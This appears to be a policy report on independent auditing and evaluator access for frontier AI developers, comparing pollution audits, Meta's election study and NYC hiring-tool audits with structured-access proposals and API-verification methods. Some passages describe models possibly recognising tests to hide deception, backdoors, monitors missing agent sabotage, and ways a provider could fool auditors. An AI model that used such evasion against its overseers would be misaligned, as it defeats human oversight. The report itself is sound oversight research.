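A company's choice of auditor can distort the result even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each auditor has a 20% chance of passing a faulty product by mistake, and their mistakes are unrelated. A company that sounds out five auditors before hiring one then has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of finding at least one who would pass it.

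An auditor has a reason to please a company that pays it and might rehire it. Economists have seen signs of this incentive in credit ratings. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

Control of the evidence is a separate problem, because even an auditor with no money at stake and no fear of dismissal can reach the wrong conclusion from incomplete records.

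### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. A private auditor visits the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measures its pollution and reports to the plant and the state regulator. Auditors had to be recertified by the regulator every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for filing inaccurate reports.

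But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about $480 on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost roughly $800. At the price plants paid, many auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the regulator at 473 plants. They randomly selected about half of them and made four changes there in 2009 and 2010:

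- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges', from $700 for the least accurate quarter of auditors to $1,050 for the most accurate half.

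Auditors reported that 7% of the plants that kept the old system exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution, while the engineering colleges found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

The new system cut false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants that hadn't hired them, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

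The plants also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the research network behind the study, puts the reduction at 28% for air and water pollutants. In the original paper, the effect was clear only for water. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

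The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was under 1.5 times the limit. More honest audits changed a plant's behaviour mainly when the plant had reason to fear a severe penalty.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced them together. The best evidence for any single change is for the accuracy bonus. Reported pollution had been falling at the plants in the new system, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, while reports from the other plants stayed flat. But the researchers didn't randomise the timing, so something else could have caused the jump. Tentative evidence also supports the surprise checks, since auditors under the old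 system became more accurate after the colleges had checked one of their clients.

No comparable evidence isolates the effect of random assignment or central payment. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor could keep a higher fee without doing more work, and if plants chose their auditors, those with a reputation for leniency would still win business. A government that copied only the random assignment couldn't count on an 80% reduction in false reports.

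Gujarat has used software to assign auditors at random across the state since 2015, according to J-PAL. National rules from India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) also require random assignment but leave audit fees to separate guidelines. If those guidelines let plants negotiate the fee, the national system will lack an important part of what the experiment tested.

### Meta's 2020 election study

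Academics who study Facebook usually have to rely on data from its owner, Meta, whereas an auditor in Gujarat could take a sample from the chimney. In 2020 Meta worked with 17 academics to study how Facebook and Instagram affected the US presidential election. Two professors, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, put the academic team together. The founders of Social Science One, which arranges partnerships between companies and universities, had recommended them to Meta, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*.

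Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money for themselves. They registered their plans in advance, had the final say on design and interpretation, and could publish whatever they found. Meta's executives weren't supposed to see the first results until a few weeks before publication. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) described the academics as having full operational and intellectual independence.

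Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, followed the project as an independent observer, watching 350 online meetings and conducting 41 interviews. He concluded that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy but shouldn't serve as a model, because the academics had only "independence by permission".

He explained this verdict in an interview, Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. The academics never had the raw data on individual users, so they had to rely on Meta's own researchers. Meta could refuse their requests on privacy or legal grounds. It also wouldn't let them invent new features for Facebook and test whether these reduced polarisation.

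Meta also influenced the order of the work. Its researchers recommended starting with the experiments, which they expected to show the smallest effects. They may have had an innocent reason, since the experiments were also the quickest to analyse. Many of the first headlines then suggested that Facebook wasn't to blame for polarisation.

One team asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After the journal *Science* accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that the team could have used network data after all, and that another team was working with a different kind. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was a misunderstanding. Former employees told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but probably wouldn't volunteer anything. An evaluator at an AI company may also miss data that they don't know to ask about.

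One of the first papers, by Guess and colleagues, had a more serious problem that came to light after publication. It compared Facebook's usual feed, sorted by an algorithm, with a feed in date order, and found that the share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the usual feed. But it didn't report that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to the usual feed during the experiment to limit false claims about the election. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed this out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024). Using other data from Meta, they estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% around the time of these changes.

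If the emergency changes cut the untrustworthy share by 24% throughout the experiment, then without them the ordinary feed would have had only about 22% less untrustworthy content than the date-ordered one (1 − 0.591/0.76). The true figure is probably between 22% and 41%, because the experiment began almost six weeks before the election and the changes came later. The estimate is also rough because the two studies measured untrustworthy content differently.

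*Science* said in an editorial that the emergency measures may have influenced the paper's conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results.

Meta had an obvious reason to make the changes that was unrelated to the study, and Bagchi and colleagues don't accuse it of rigging the result. But the academics' protections, which included committing to their plans in advance, left Meta free to change the feed they were studying. An AI developer could similarly update a model or its filters during an evaluation, so evaluators should ask for a dated list of every change.

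### Hiring tools in New York

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent audit every year and publish the results. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If the tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.7 (35 divided by 50). In US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination.

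In late 2023, 155 students searched for these audits as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 18 of the 391 employers had published an audit and 13 had posted the required notice telling applicants about the tool. Of the 267 advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had published an audit.

The other employers may not have broken the law. It covers a tool only if the tool largely replaces human judgement, for example because its score counts for more than any other factor. Each employer decides whether that is true of its own hiring, and two employers could use the same software but only one of them would need an audit. An employer that published nothing might have no such tool, might still be looking for an auditor, or might be hiding a bad result. Outsiders can't tell whether it has complied, a situation the researchers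 call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

The audits that employers did publish had suspiciously good results, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many, and possibly most, tools on the market would fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

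Employers had a good financial reason not to publish their audits. The fine for not publishing could in theory reach $547,500 a year, but an unfavorable audit could help applicants or federal regulators bring a much more expensive discrimination case. An honest auditor couldn't solve this problem, because the employer decided whether anyone saw the report.

Auditors also had trouble getting evidence. Most employers lease their tools, so neither they nor their auditors can usually examine the vendor's training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the law's rules let employers omit some historical data if they disclose this, and mostly leave auditors to work out how to access the tool and what evidence to collect.

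Gerchick and colleagues (2025) could find only 44 public audit reports under New York City's Local Law 144 by November 2024. Officials who could question employers learned more. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the state comptroller reported 17 possible violations among 32 companies in December 2025, while the city's enforcement agency had found one among the same companies.

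An AI developer that uses the EU Code of Practice's exemptions from outside testing should at least have to say so publicly and explain why, so that outsiders don't have to guess.

### AI evaluators in 2026

METR's work at Anthropic avoids direct payment, but it has most of the other weaknesses.

| Arrangement | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Who supplies the evidence | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
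| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The auditor takes samples | The plant |
| Gujarat, experiment | The researchers, at random | A central fund | The auditor takes samples, with surprise checks | Not the plant |
| Meta election study | Two professors recommended to Meta | Meta, but only for research costs | Meta | Meta could refuse requests |
| Local Law 144 | The employer | The employer | The employer and the tool's vendor | The employer |
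| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors, though Anthropic provides free AI use | Anthropic | Anthropic |

METR says it takes no funding from the leading AI companies. Its *Progress Report* (2025) asks for donations instead, and says each of METR's three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. But METR does accept free use of the companies' models. It used $400,000 of credits to investigate OpenAI's agents, which is about 8% of that $5 million. Free credits are less worrying than a fee, because METR can't pay salaries with them. But if a company withdrew them, METR would have to find the money elsewhere or do less analysis.

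Accenture's position is closer to that of Gujarat's old auditors, because Anthropic chose it and pays it, though it has a much bigger reputation to protect than a small pollution auditor. Duflo and colleagues write that reputation can help, especially in a market with few auditors, but they point out that even very concentrated markets in the United States haven't kept reporting reliable without regulatory oversight.

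Staff also move between the companies and their evaluators. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that METR hired the economist Tom Cunningham, previously a data scientist at OpenAI, and that an Anthropic employee recently left to join METR. Curi also reports that a lead investigator of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

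AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and that people from the leading companies are well suited to testing models. This is a good argument for letting evaluators hire them, but not for letting them assess their former employer. METR could assign someone who has just left Anthropic to test OpenAI's or Google's models and lose very little expertise.

METR has another potential conflict of interest. It advises AI companies on their safety policies, so it could judge a company against rules it helped write. India's new rules bar environmental auditors from auditing their own earlier work.

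Critics have also singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good. Many people in the movement fear a catastrophe caused by AI. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the leading AI companies.

These accusations imply opposite biases. An evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to play down a danger, while one who already expects a catastrophe may be too quick to see signs of it. There is no reason to assume they cancel out. Replacing METR's staff with consultants who have no strong views on AI risk might reduce the second bias, but it would make the first worse if developers chose and paid the consultants. Having a second team with different views examine the same evidence would be a more useful check.

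### Assignment, pooled funding and accreditation

The Gujarat experiment supports having an outside body assign evaluators and pay them from a common fund, and having someone else repeat part of their work. A levy on AI companies could finance the fund, and Anthropic has spoken in favour of pooled funding.

Assigning auditors by lottery works only if the company has to accept the auditor it is given. In Gujarat, audits were compulsory, and the regulator could close a plant that didn't submit one, or cut off its water and electricity. Even so, about 30% of the plants in the study submitted no audit in a given year, some because they disputed that the rule applied to them. An AI developer that admits evaluators voluntarily could turn away any evaluator it disliked.

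Repeat checks would work well for some AI tests. For example, a second team could rerun a random fifth of an evaluator's attempts to get a model to write attack code and compare the results. Broad judgements, such as METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models, are harder to check. Nobody has an equivalent of the engineering colleges' readings to compare these judgements with, so a fund couldn't pay a bonus for accuracy.

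Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for evaluators, overseen by a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. They also want evaluators to disclose their financial ties, and they propose standard contracts to stop companies from shopping for a lenient evaluator and cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and evaluators. Some contributors to the paper work for METR and Apollo Research, which could get more work under such a system.

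Accreditation would help keep out incompetent evaluators, but Gujarat's experience suggests that it would do little about evaluators' dependence on the companies they evaluate. Every auditor there had a certificate and could lose it for false reporting, yet they still falsely passed almost three in ten readings. The colleges' surprise visits made false reports much easier to detect. An accrediting body that only examined evaluators' qualifications and paperwork would miss similar false reporting.

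Evaluators have also tried to set common terms. METR's staff contributed to AEF-1, a standard for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. If all the leading evaluators insisted on the same minimum terms, a developer couldn't get easier ones by switching between them. But a consultancy that hadn't adopted the standard could still win work by offering easier terms, unless regulators or customers refused to accept its reports.

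The main practical objection to all these remedies is that there are few qualified evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while only a handful of organisations can assess the most advanced AI models. A strict ban on past ties could leave nobody to do the work, and accrediting new evaluators quickly could lower the standard.

The shortage of evaluators is less severe for periodic assessments than for keeping evaluators permanently inside every company. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 140 working days. Two such assessments a year at each of four developers would take about 1,120 days, or about five people working full-time. Permanently placing six evaluators at each developer, as many as METR had at Anthropic, would take 24 people, not counting specialists in biology or security.

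Better funding could also attract more evaluators. In Gujarat, the central fund paid nearly twice the usual price, and auditors offered to do more work than the experiment needed. AI evaluators take longer to train, so their supply would grow more slowly.

Random assignment could still help if only two or three teams were qualified. A company could guess which team it would get, but it couldn't replace a team for writing a harsh report. An AI evaluator needs time to learn how a company works, so each assignment should probably last several years. Duflo and colleagues suggest terms of more than a year for complex audits.

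## Proposals for structured access

Most proposals for what auditors should see build on structured access, in which the developer keeps a model on its own servers and limits what each user can do with it. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposed this as a way to stop people from misusing AI, and other researchers later adapted it for checking developers.

### A plan to prevent misuse

Developers at the time were debating which parts of their work to publish. Shevlane argued that publishing some parts and withholding others works badly for software. For example, Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT often gave offensive replies, so they released the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users could do nothing with the model unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of it. A developer also can't take back a file it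 has published or stop people from passing it on.

People can use a model without having a copy of it. Shevlane compared this to a keycard that opens only certain rooms of a building. OpenAI already offered GPT-3 this way. Approved customers sent text through an API, and OpenAI could monitor them, forbid uses such as spam and cut off anyone who broke the rules. Shevlane called these restrictions use controls. Use controls depend on a second set of controls that stop users from copying the model or training away its safeguards.

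The plan left the developer in charge because someone has to hold the model, monitor its use and withdraw access, and the developer was already doing this. Shevlane expected critics to say that this would concentrate power, and replied that publishing a model doesn't share out that power either, because each user can then do as they like but has no say in what others do. Governments or independent bodies could instead set the rules for access and require developers to give outside researchers a minimum level of access. Shevlane also suggested a central repository that would host many companies' models and decide who could do what with each.

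Structured access is a good reply to people who want every model published. It helps an overseer much less, unless a government steps in, because a developer that can monitor users, limit their requests and cut them off also controls its own audit. For instance, Shevlane suggested that a researcher could send the developer a program for analysing a model's internals, and the developer would run it and return the results. The researcher would have to trust that the developer had run it on the right model.

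### What outside researchers need

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) asked what access safety researchers would need and sorted it into five categories: querying a model, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying those internals, and having background information such as the training data. They then counted how often published safety papers had relied on each kind, and interviewed AI researchers about their work.

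Their aim was "minimally sufficient access", the least that lets a researcher do a particular study. It varies considerably from one study to another.

| Kind of study | What the researcher needs |
|---|---|
| Measuring what a model can do | Repeated queries, preferably after fine-tuning the model for the task |
| Studying abilities that only the largest models have | The largest models |
| Explaining why a model has an ability | Details of its design and training |
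| Interpretability (working out how a model produces its answers) | The ability to read and change weights and activations |

Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build "research APIs" for trusted researchers. Researchers could use these to see exactly which model was answering and the probability it assigned to each word, to keep using old versions, and to fine-tune models. They could also compare families of models that differ in one respect, such as size, to test whether a behaviour appears only in larger models.

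None of these core features lets a researcher inspect or change a model's internals, although Bucknall and Trager found that interpretability research often needs both. Their interviewees thought such research would be especially valuable for evaluations if it matured, but disagreed about how likely it was to mature. Leaving out this access made sense in 2023, but it makes less sense now that Goyal and colleagues have shown how much even one hidden layer can help to detect familiar lies.

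The count of published papers probably understates what researchers need, because some researchers dropped projects for lack of access and never published them. The interviews partly correct for this. A bigger problem is that researchers can identify "minimally sufficient" access in advance only if they already know their question. METR's investigators at OpenAI learned what was missing from their data only after they started reading it, and they needed two more visits. Investigators therefore need the right to ask for more access, as well as a list of permitted tools.

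Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that an access system must also protect evaluators' unpublished test questions from the developer.

### Model access, information and time

Charnock and colleagues applied the idea of structured access to testing models for dangerous capabilities. The EU's Code of Practice provides for "appropriate" access for evaluators but doesn't define the term, so they divided access into three parts (use of the model, information about it and time to study it) and combined these into three levels. Each level includes everything in the one before.

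| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries, chain of thought, versions saved during training, versions that don't refuse, filters the evaluator can switch off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, word probabilities, choice of sampling method, the filters' responses | All activations and gradients, fine-tuning with the evaluator's own measure of error, full access to the filters |
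| Training data | Topics included and excluded | Nothing | Detailed contents, how the company selected them |
| Deployment | System prompt, the model's tools and permissions | Non-public tool configurations, settings used when the model runs | Design of the software that lets the model act as an agent |
| Company's own tests | Brief statements about them | Detailed description of the methods | Full reports and transcripts |
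| Safety measures | List of measures, design and performance of filters | Nothing | Filter thresholds, safety training data, rules for staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | Nothing | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | Minor updates, low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, releases that depend on the result |

More of one kind of access can sometimes make up for less of another. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 tries. An evaluator who can only send queries needs about 3,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing it. An evaluator who can also see the model's word probabilities can calculate the chance of that exact answer directly, so they need far less time.

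But a complete list of the training data may not reveal a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour) that white-box methods could find. An evaluator with only a week also can't make much use of thousands of pages of documents.

AL2 adds less than its description, "grey-box model access and substantial information", suggests. It provides no more training data, information on safety measures or guaranteed time than AL1. Charnock and colleagues based the level partly on current practice, and no leading company appeared to have disclosed more training data to evaluators. They took its other features from separate cases, such as OpenAI's fine-tuning service and the details of safety filters that OpenAI and Anthropic gave to UK AISI and CAISI. They think companies could offer all of AL2 today. They said that as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access, the main feature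 of AL3, on a closed model.

The proposal matches safeguards to particular risks instead of assigning a fixed set to each access level. Many apply at any level, including confidentiality agreements, accounts that expire automatically and access only to the files an evaluator needs. Its suggested safeguards for AL2 include APIs, protected hardware and the division of sensitive duties among several people. White-box work could take place through an API or at the developer's offices. For the transcripts in AL3, a company could redact hazardous details that aren't central to the results, or show the most dangerous reports only to evaluators with strong security. A dedicated liaison would reduce the burden on the company's other staff.

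The tests of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 show how the scale works. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a quarter of the time AL1 requires, so the evaluation fell short of that level regardless of their other access. Apollo was concerned that the model's low rate of deception might reflect its ability to recognise tests. According to Charnock and colleagues, full internal reports and transcripts could help settle such questions, but the scale requires companies to provide them only at AL3, and nobody could have studied them properly in a few days.

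The levels also do little to specify when in a model's life testing should happen. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the final version of a model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A company could let its own staff use a model for months with no outside check, then grant AL3 access shortly before release. Apollo, which is itself preparing to become an embedded evaluator, wants evaluators to have access equivalent to an employee's.

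### How far a reader can rely on the result

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which indicate how confident the reader of an audit can be in its conclusions and what the auditor could still have missed. Brundage leads AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits.

| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | What the auditor could still miss | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
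| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Any deliberate concealment, gaps between documents and practice | Now |
| AAL-2 | Months | $1 million or more | Secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring equipment | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027 |

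The cost estimates are very uncertain, and the dates for the top two levels assumed large investments soon after January 2026. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for leading developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

They want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate report on one model can still give a false impression of the company. The company may run an internal model with fewer safeguards and wider permissions. It may loosen a filter the day after the test, so that the same weights behave differently, or it may secure its public API but store the weights with little protection. An evaluator could have excellent access to one model under Charnock and colleagues' levels and still see none of this.

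METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic doesn't match any single level on either scale. It resembled AAL-2 in that it lasted eleven weeks and used staff interviews and internal data. But an AAL-2 auditor should repeat some of the company's own tests and rely mainly on direct evidence, whereas METR relied on Anthropic's records of how unreleased models had performed. The assessment lasted nearly three times as long as AL1 requires, but it would not meet AL1, which also requires the ability to query the model. METR was studying the pace of research, so it needed Anthropic's records more than it needed to query a model.

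### RUSI's framework starts from security

Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts, including some from leading developers, and built a matrix that rates how much each kind of access increases each security risk. When an evaluator asks for access, the developer can look up the risks and choose safeguards. The framework covers private evaluators and independent researchers who test closed models, but not regulators.

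The matrix gives its highest ratings to permission to change a model's internals, since someone with that permission could plant a backdoor or remove safeguards. Even ordinary queries get a "high" rating for the risk of jailbreaks, though finding jailbreaks is part of a safeguard tester's job. The paper explains elsewhere why outside testing matters, but the matrix rates only the dangers of giving access, so a developer that consulted only the matrix would see no downside to refusing access.

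RUSI's paper adopts the names AL1 to AL3 from Charnock and colleagues but changes some of what the levels include. The original AL1 includes the chain of thought and the system prompt, while RUSI's version includes the raw chain of thought and the system prompt only at AL2. A developer and an evaluator could therefore sign a contract for "AL1 access" and disagree about what it includes. Until there are agreed definitions, contracts should list the specific tools and documents.

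Hurel and colleagues make developers responsible for every technical safeguard, such as expiring passwords and restricted test environments, and have developers and evaluators share most of the other duties. They also recommend logging evaluators' sessions and reviewing patterns in their queries to catch theft. This conflicts with Brundage and colleagues' demand that developers not observe the tests. A third party could resolve the conflict by keeping the logs and opening them only if it suspects theft.

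### Who decides, who pays and what happens after a refusal

The proposals go into much more detail about what to provide than about how to make a developer provide it.

| Proposal | Who decides the level | Who pays | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shevlane | The developer, unless a government or independent body sets rules | The developer pays for the servers | No penalty unless a government requires access |
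| Bucknall and Trager | In practice, the developer that runs the research API | The developer builds the API | Researchers drop or narrow their projects |
| Charnock and colleagues | The company, according to the model's risk | The company's staff supervise access; no rule on evaluators' fees | No penalty in the levels themselves |
| Brundage and colleagues | Left open, with recommended minimums | From AAL-3, someone other than the audited company | The auditor assumes the worst unless the company gives a good reason; an independent body settles disputes |
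| Hurel and colleagues | Developer and evaluator, by contract or memorandum | The developer provides the technical safeguards | The evaluator has only the rights in its agreement |

Only Brundage and colleagues propose a consequence for refusing access that doesn't depend on new law. That consequence would matter most if someone with money or power relied on the audit. They therefore want governments to require audits when buying AI systems, especially for health and defence, and to settle whether insurance has to cover harm from AI. A developer that lost a large contract over a bad audit would have a strong reason to open its files.

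### Access without agreed standards of evidence

Several leading companies promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators access. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), published that month, asked how to make sure the evaluations would produce useful results.

Cotra explains why this is hard. Companies report their models' scores on tests of alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend), but outsiders struggle to tell whether training made a model safer or just taught it to do well on the tests. Giving an evaluator the weights doesn't establish what result would count as safe, so two evaluators with AL3 access could run the same experiments and reach opposite conclusions, and a reader would have no agreed way to choose between them.

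As a partial solution, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building each evaluation around a safety claim that the evaluator can confirm or disprove. Suppose a developer claims that its monitor misses no more than 1% of an agent's sabotage attempts. An evaluator stages 300 varied attempts, and the monitor misses ten. If the claim were true, ten or more misses would occur in only about one in a thousand such tests, so the evaluator can reject it. If the developer had claimed only that its monitoring was "robust", the two could have disagreed about whether ten misses disproved the claim.

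This works well for monitors and filters, but less well for the risk of humans losing control of AI, which researchers can't yet measure reliably. A developer could also choose only easy claims, which is why Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own criteria.

The Brookings title correctly distinguishes access from evidence, but that is no reason to postpone access until experts agree on standards. METR found the difference between Anthropic's public and private estimates by reading both, without any agreed standard. Researchers also need to study real models and records to find out which tests work. Meanwhile, evaluators should publish what result would have changed their minds.

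### Access that a developer can withdraw

Even AL3 access depends on the developer's goodwill if the developer can reduce or end it at any time. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach will lead to meaningful oversight. OpenAI has shown how easily a developer can narrow a voluntary promise. On 12 September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give embedded evaluators employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but concluded that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI described the agreements as a first phase, so it may still offer more access, but nobody can require it to do so.

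Supporters of voluntary access can reply that publicity discourages companies from breaking their promises. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking all leading developers to host several independent evaluators and to let them disclose the terms of their access and where their conclusions differ. The signatories also want evaluators to refuse any payment that depends on their findings. If a company cut an evaluator's access from AL2 to AL1 under these conditions, outsiders would find out. But publicity alone wouldn't restore the access, and a company may prefer public criticism to a damaging report.

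Shevlane's answer, that governments can regulate structured access, is stronger. The European Commission can already order access to a model, although it hasn't announced such an order. In the US, an Illinois law, SB 315, will make some audits compulsory from 1 January 2028. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries. Cost is a weak objection for these companies, since a $1 million audit would take less than 0.2% of their annual revenue.

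Under the Illinois law, a developer can no longer refuse an audit. The law doesn't necessarily give the auditor AL2 access, because checking whether a developer follows its rules may require far less access than testing what its model can do. Since the developer commissions the audit, it could also choose a lenient auditor, as factories did in Gujarat. Regulators could fix much of this by assigning the auditor and specifying which models and records the developer must open to the auditor.

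## Technical ways to check what the developer supplies

A regulator that orders a developer to provide access to a model still has to trust the developer about which model it provides. The developer could, deliberately or by accident, let an evaluator test a different version from the one customers use, or hand over logs with a week missing. Studying the model's answers more closely only partly solves this problem. In the experiment by Goyal, Cen and Ho, the auditor missed many swapped answers even when it could see the models' internals.

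Each of the better checks needs something an overseer may not have, such as a trusted copy of the model, special hardware or the developer's cooperation.

### Comparing two sets of replies

Statistical tests need the least cooperation. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, and many companies run the models and sell access through APIs. A company can cut its costs by quantizing a model (storing its weights less precisely), but this slightly changes the replies. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a statistical test that customers can use to check for such changes.

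The tester first runs Meta's published weights and collects about 250 reference replies, ten to each of 25 prompts. The tester then sends the same prompts to the company's API and measures how far apart the two sets of replies are. Gao and colleagues compared replies in pairs and counted the positions where both had the same character or word fragment. The distance is the average match within the reference set, plus the average match within the API's set, minus twice the average match between the two sets.

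Suppose two reference replies match at 12 positions on average, two API replies match at 14, and a reference reply matches an API reply at 10. The distance is 12 + 14 − 2 × 10, or 6. If both sets came from the same model, the three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero. To decide how large a distance is suspicious, the tester can randomly split all the replies into two groups 1,000 times, measuring the distance each time. If fewer than 1% of the splits give a distance as large as the original, the tester concludes that the models differ.

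In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints (each is one company's version of one model) from nine companies. Eleven didn't match Meta's weights, including every Perplexity endpoint. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as a different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each audit cost less than $1.

A mismatch doesn't prove dishonesty, because a software bug or an undisclosed setting could cause it. The test can also miss real changes, so a match isn't proof of honesty. In simulations with 250 replies, it had a median 77.4% chance of detecting that someone had quantized the model or added a watermark (a hidden statistical signature) to its text.

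The test also needs a trusted reference, because it shows only whether two samples differ. If both samples came from the same weakened model, they would match. Anyone can download Llama's weights and generate a reference sample, but only the developer has the weights of a closed model such as Claude.

An overseer can instead use an API's earlier replies as the reference. This reveals changes but doesn't show whether the first model was the right one. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks of 189 endpoints over more than four months, using the probabilities that some APIs report for each word. The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. When they asked providers about some of these, Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) offers a cheaper method for APIs that return only text. It finds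 prompts whose replies change greatly when the model changes slightly, then keeps sending those prompts.

An evaluator inside the company could get a better reference by sampling the model there, then compare those replies with the public API's after launch. The filters and system prompt would have to be the same in both places, or the test might flag an honest developer.

### When only some answers come from another model

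A developer that replaced only a fraction of its answers would be harder to catch. Suppose 5% of answers come from another model, and the overseer can recognise each of them from a single reply. With 60 random queries, the overseer would have a 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, chance of missing the swap. But one reply is rarely enough to identify a model. If the overseer could recognise only one in five of the substitutes, each query would have a 1% chance of exposing the swap, and the overseer would miss it 55% of the time with 60 queries. Reducing that to 5% would take about 300 queries.

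Real substitutes can be even harder to recognise. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained software to distinguish the replies of quantized models from those of the originals, but the software did no better than guessing. They also tried Gao and colleagues' test on a mixture in which a fifth of the replies came from a quantized model. The test detected the mixture only about 5% of the time, which is as often as it would wrongly flag an honest provider. Asking a model for its name doesn't work either, because a provider can tell the model to give a false one.

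TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) improves on this by looking for individual replies that the advertised model would be very unlikely to write. An honest provider's unusual settings tend to shift all the replies, while substituting another model for some requests leaves a few odd ones. This test also needs a reliable account of how the advertised model behaves.

A provider can also recognise an auditor's queries and send them to the right model. Drawing the prompts from ordinary use would make them harder to recognise, but Cai and colleagues conclude that no software method available to users works reliably against a determined provider.

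### Asking the hardware what it is running

An overseer gets a much stronger guarantee if the computer's chip confirms which software is running. Confidential computing uses chips that keep a program and its data in a protected area, called an enclave, and encrypt the enclave's memory. The machine's operator can switch the enclave off but shouldn't be able to read its contents.

An outsider can find out what the enclave is running through remote attestation, which relies on hashes. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a completely different hash. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a process that works roughly like this:

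1. The chip maker puts a secret in each chip and publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise the chip's signature.
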